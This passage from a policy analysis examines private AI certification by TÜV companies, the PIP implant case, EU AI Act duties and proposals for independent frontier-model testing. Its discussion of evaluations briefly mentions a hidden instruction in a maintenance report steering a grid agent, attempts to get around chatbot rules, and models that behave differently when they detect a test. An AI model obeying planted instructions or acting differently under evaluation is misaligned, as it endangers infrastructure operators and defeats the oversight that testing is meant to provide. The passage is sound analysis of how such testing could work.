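### When the client pays the certifier

The 55% who trust independent testers most are relying on that independence, but the main objection to private certification is that the testers are not independent enough. The company that wants the certificate chooses and pays the tester, and if one tester is strict, the company can take its next product to another. This can influence even an honest tester, because an extra day of testing costs money, annoys the customer and usually turns up nothing.

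The joint programme reduces this problem somewhat, because the TÜV companies share one set of criteria and cannot easily compete by offering a softer standard. They can still compete by applying the criteria less strictly, particularly where these require judgement, and customers can also choose other seals.

The TÜV companies' best-known failure involved breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, another of the lab's owners, was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer. PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel specified in its approved documents. By the time the French authorities established this in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

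According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited the manufacturer, PIP, eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. The claimant, a German patient, argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

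TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deliberately deceived it, and that its job was to assess the quality system and the design documents, not to test implants. This defence has considerable merit. PIP's founder admitted hiding the unapproved gel from the auditors, and a criminal court in Marseille convicted him of fraud in 2013. The Court of Justice also held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the patient's claim a few months after that ruling.

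French courts took longer and disagreed with one another. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015, and the Court of Cassation set the reversal aside in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent, and the litigation continued.

The case shows that a tester can follow a procedure for ten years, satisfy the courts of its own country, and still certify a product that differs from the one on paper. It does not show that TÜV Rheinland overlooked the fraud to keep a customer. AI Risk Coverage could also miss such a difference because it relies on documents and visits. AI Assurance is less likely to miss it because someone tests the product, but only if the provider submits the same version that it sells.

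Accreditation is one safeguard in private certification. TÜV-Verband says it confirms a tester's competence, impartiality and reliability. It should keep out incompetent firms and catch habitual carelessness, but it offers less protection against a single bad certificate because accreditors cannot repeat every assessment. State supervision of notified bodies did not uncover the PIP fraud either. It is unclear whether the joint AI programme will run under accreditation.

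Liability gives testers a financial reason to be careful. The AI Act requires notified bodies to insure themselves for their conformity assessments, but this requirement doesn't cover voluntary certificates. For those, the tester's duties come mainly from its contract with the client, who is least likely to complain about leniency. A family that lost benefits because of a certified care assistant would need another legal basis for a claim against the tester, and the PIP patients' experience suggests that this could take many years. Damage to the TÜV name may be the stronger deterrent, although TÜV Rheinland remains a notified body for medical devices even after the PIP case.

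Surveillance audits address the PIP problem most directly, provided that some of them are unannounced. EU medical device law now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme for AI has more frequent checks, with a monitoring audit every year and recertification after three years, but a system can still be updated many times between audits.

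Surprise checks are much easier with AI than with implants. A tester could open an ordinary customer account, ask the care assistant a new set of questions and compare the answers with the certification results. This would take hours instead of days and could reveal an unreported update or a provider that had submitted a better version than it sells. If the final criteria provide for such checks, and the TÜV companies publish the version, the properties tested and the results, an AI Assurance certificate would deserve a fair amount of trust for those properties. A seal without this information would show little more than that the provider paid for an assessment and passed it.

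## What does the lab propose for general-purpose and frontier models?

The care assistant's provider can test its own product, but it has little influence over the product's underlying language model, and a flaw in that model may appear in thousands of other products. The AI Act therefore places separate duties on companies that make general-purpose models. TÜV AI.Lab and TÜV-Verband want independent testers to have a much larger role than these duties give them.

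### The duties in the AI Act

Article 53 has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Their providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

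A model poses a systemic risk if it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU market. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The provider must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Most models called "frontier models", a term from policy debate, probably belong to this group.

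General-purpose models do not need a certificate from a notified body before release, because conformity assessment applies to high-risk systems, not to models. While experts were still drafting the Code of Practice, The Decoder noted that the Act does not provide for external audits of these models. Recital 114 mentions adversarial testing but allows the developer to do it internally.

The Code fills part of this gap. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, that helps providers comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to let qualified outside evaluators test models with systemic risk. Signatories may go without these evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they search for suitable evaluators and find none.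 The developer chooses the evaluators, and a company can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025.

The Commission's AI Office is mainly responsible for monitoring and enforcing these rules, according to slides from the Bundesnetzagentur. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines and to restrict or recall a model. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. The AI Office can use these powers to investigate particular cases, but it does not approve each model before release.

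It would also struggle to do so with its present staff. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who led the work on the Code's safety chapter called the office's employees exceptional but too few. They added that urgent deadlines leave nobody with the job of following developments at the frontier.

### The white paper on frontier AI

The lab and the association published a joint white paper in autumn 2026. TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* summarises the paper's demands as independent tests, Europe's own testing expertise and a binding international safety framework. A longer article, *Frontier-KI*, appeared in the IT magazine *manage it* on 3 November. It stresses that the paper is a political demand and that no general duty of this kind exists yet.

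The paper calls for evaluations during development, before release and in operation. Each can find problems that the others miss. If an evaluation finds a problem during development, the developer can still change the training. A test just before release examines something close to the version that people will use. Monitoring in operation covers uses that nobody anticipated.

Testers would look at a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the real conditions of use together. Suppose a software company builds an agent on an American frontier model and sells it to a German grid operator, which lets it reroute power when a line fails. To test capabilities, testers might check whether the model can find security holes in control software. To test safeguards, they would check whether it refuses to exploit those holes when an attacker hides an instruction in a maintenance report. The conditions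 of use include which switches the agent can operate and whether an engineer has time to stop it. Because of these conditions, a model that is harmless in a chat window could be dangerous on the grid, though even a fairly capable model could be safe there if it can only make suggestions.

The paper proposes that independent testing organisations contribute their knowledge of particular sectors, such as industrial plants, transport and energy supply. This is the most convincing role for the TÜV companies, which already know how such equipment fails. It would also extend the law considerably. Critical infrastructure falls under Annex III, so the maker of the grid agent currently needs no outside tester even if the agent is high-risk.

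It is less clear who would test the underlying model. The AI Office and the new German institute are the obvious public candidates, but private testing organisations could do it on their behalf. The paper calls for Germany and Europe to be able to judge risks for themselves, even when a model comes from elsewhere, as nearly all of the most capable ones do. European testers can examine a released model through its public interface, but they depend on the developer for access to an unreleased one unless the law gives them a right to it. A binding international framework would also help most with unreleased models, since without one a developer could release a model elsewhere first and leave Europeans to deal with the consequences.

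One practical question that seems to be open is who would pay for frontier testing. If developers hired their own testers, the testers would have the same conflict of interest as issuers of voluntary certificates, because they would be paid by the companies they assess. A public authority could avoid much of this problem by choosing the tester, setting the fee and charging the developer afterwards. Tax funding would also work, though taxpayers would then cover a cost that very rich companies cause.

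TÜV-Verband said in its *Stellungnahme zu AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023) that notified bodies usually need comprehensive access to assess a high-risk system, including to source code and training data. For a frontier model, source code reveals little about behaviour. Testers would learn more from a version without the usual safeguards, since it shows what the model could do if someone got around them. They would also need the developer's own test results, enough computing power and enough time. The Code of Practice already provides for some outside access to versions with few safeguards, so this demand is not unrealistic. However, more people would then handle the most dangerous version of the model, and a testing company would need security good enough to keep out state-backed hackers.

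### TÜV-Verband's call for mandatory tests

TÜV-Verband had already made a stricter demand on its own, calling on 21 September 2026 for mandatory tests of especially powerful models before they enter the market. Its president, Dirk Stenkamp, argued that recent security incidents had shown the dangers of new models. A few days earlier, the news report *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026) had described TÜV's position that involving testers only during development is not enough.

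The association proposed that either authorities or independent testing organisations with a public mandate could carry out the tests. The TÜV companies have a large stake in the second option, because they would get no work if authorities did all the testing. The association also asked for more resources for the AI Office and the German institute, and for international agreements to lead to binding safety requirements.

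The EU would have to amend the AI Act to introduce such a regime. It had just postponed and narrowed other parts of the Act when the association made its demand, so there is little sign that it wants to add an approval procedure. Neither the German government nor the Commission appears to have responded publicly to the demand or the white paper.

### Germany's AI security institute

Germany now has a body that could carry out part of the work. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that the National Security Council decided on 8 June to set it up and that the government announced its establishment on 31 August. It began as a virtual institution in Berlin, with the BSI providing staff and resources for security and the Bundesnetzagentur providing them for safety. The government plans to expand it in a second phase but has not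 settled its legal form or permanent location.

In June TÜV-Verband welcomed the institute and asked for close links between research and practice. The institute could provide the independent model-evaluation capacity the white paper calls for, while the TÜV companies could contribute their knowledge of plants and vehicles. The government's plan to share security-relevant findings with businesses would fit this arrangement.

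The institute would fit less easily into a system of mandatory approval, because the government has given it a purely non-regulatory role. Pralle and colleagues explain that developers may hesitate to share an unreleased model if they fear that the Bundesnetzagentur could use what the institute learns to ask the Commission for enforcement. If the institute's findings decided whether a model could be sold, developers would have even more reason to keep things from it, and access would have to become compulsory.

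A German institute could not block a model under the AI Act, since only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The sensible division would have the institute evaluate models and the AI Office decide on enforcement, with developers legally required to give both access. The institute would then lose some of the trust that its non-regulatory role is supposed to create.

Money and staff are further obstacles. The British institute, which Germany partly takes as its model, has £66 million a year and pays better than the rest of the civil service, according to Pralle and colleagues. Most German proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year. Ordinary public-sector pay may be too low to attract people whom AI companies also want to hire, and the TÜV companies would have to compete for them too.

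Industry associations support the institute. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) argues that the government lacks a detailed enough picture of what frontier models can do, and cites the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Lobbyregister's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026) records a similar call from KI Bundesverband, an association of AI companies, which is worried about AI-supported cyberattacks and dependence on other countries. This support does not imply support for mandatory testing, because industry associations have asked for a research mandate clearly separate from enforcement, which is almost the opposite of a licensing body.

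### Arguments for outside testing

A developer that has spent billions on a model wants to release it, and the people who judge its safety usually work for the same company. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether those people are honest and competent. Researchers at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, recommended in 2024 that independent third parties evaluate models with systemic risk, to avoid conflicts of interest. They expected that a specialised market for these evaluations could emerge.

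The Code of Practice weakens this argument somewhat, because it already involves outside evaluators. But the developer still chooses them, and the exceptions leave it some discretion. Requiring an authority to choose the evaluator would be a modest change and would address much of the problem.

The case for testing before release is strongest for models whose weights the developer publishes. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove the safeguards and no authority can recall the copies. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can still correct a mistake after release, though perhaps not before someone has done serious damage.

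The white paper's other main argument is that dangers can arise from how people use a model. An incident during tests of an unreleased OpenAI model supports this. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Cybersecurity Incident During AI Evaluation Highlights the Importance of Independent AI Assurance* (2026) attributes it to the interplay between the model, its tools, its permissions and the technical infrastructure. TÜV AUSTRIA, a separate firm, sells assessments of whole systems and so has its own reason to reach this conclusion, but the conclusion seems right. The incident also happened before release, so a test at market entry would have come too late to prevent it. This supports the white paper's plan to test during development rather than only once at the end. The incident also shows that testing can itself be dangerous if the test environment is not secure.

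### The TÜV companies' interest and experience

The TÜV companies would gain a new market from mandatory testing. Lobbyregister's *TÜV-Verband e.V* (2026) classes the TÜV-Verband as a business association. Lobbyregister's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) describes the association's lobbying on the recent amendments as representing the view of testing bodies, and lists clear rules on tests of general-purpose models among its aims. In 2023 the association also asked, without success, for a requirement that notified bodies certify every high-risk system.

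Stenkamp has a more direct interest. He is chief executive of TÜV NORD, one of the lab's owners, and already held that post when the association's members elected him president in June 2026, according to TÜV-Verband. heise online's *TÜV Nord develops test methods for AI and LLMs* reported earlier that he wanted the company to be a pioneer in AI testing methods. In a 2025 interview about the rules for general-purpose AI, TÜV NORD named its own subsidiary TÜVIT as an example of an independent third party that could test such systems.

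This is a reason to let someone other than the TÜV companies decide which tests are compulsory and who may carry them out. It does not make the argument for independent testing wrong, and the researchers at ZEW, which is not a testing company, reached a similar conclusion. The AI Act already requires the experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model to be independent of AI providers, so a TÜV company with AI developers among its customers might not qualify.

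Experience is a bigger problem. There is no public evidence that TÜV AI.Lab has itself tested a general-purpose model, and no frontier evaluation by its owners seems to be public either. The owners do sell security testing to companies that use AI. TÜV Rheinland's *KI-Systeme effektiv absichern* (2025) promotes penetration tests for businesses that build language models into products such as chatbots. In these tests, testers attack a system to find its weak points. TÜV SÜD offers a similar service, based on published frameworks for AI risks and known forms of attack.

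Some of these skills would carry over, since both kinds of work involve trying to make a model misbehave. But in a penetration test of a customer's chatbot, testers check whether an attacker can extract data or get around its rules. In a frontier evaluation, they may have to find out whether a model could help a novice produce a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. A testing company needs biologists, machine-learning researchers and a lot of computing power for that. The TÜV companies could build such teams or hire specialists, but they have not shown that they can do this work now.

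### Immature tests and the cost of delay

Even experienced evaluators lack tests that could support a simple pass or fail. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, points out that frontier testing often looks for dangerous capabilities instead of verifying safety or reliability. If testers fail to get a model to plan a cyberattack, this shows only that they could not do it with their tools in the time they had. Someone with better tools may succeed a month later, so the result would not justify certifying the model as safe.

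A compulsory regime would also need a limit above which a model may not be sold. It is hard to say how much help with a cyberattack is too much, particularly since the same ability lets defenders find and repair security holes. Setting the limit is a political decision about acceptable risk, which neither a testing company nor a research institute should make alone.

Delay also has drawbacks. If a developer released a new version every sixteen weeks and the European test added eight weeks, European users would be one version behind half the time. Hospitals and grid operators would wait longer for better defences, while attackers could use the newer version from abroad. If even small updates needed approval, a developer might also take longer to fix a known fault.

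Good design could reduce these burdens a lot. Testers could work during the developer's own evaluation instead of after it, and the law could limit full tests to major new versions and set a deadline for results. A reasonable first step would be to require access and outside evaluation before release, but not yet a passing result. The AI Office would see the results in time to act on a clear danger, and evaluators would gain the experience needed to set a pass mark.
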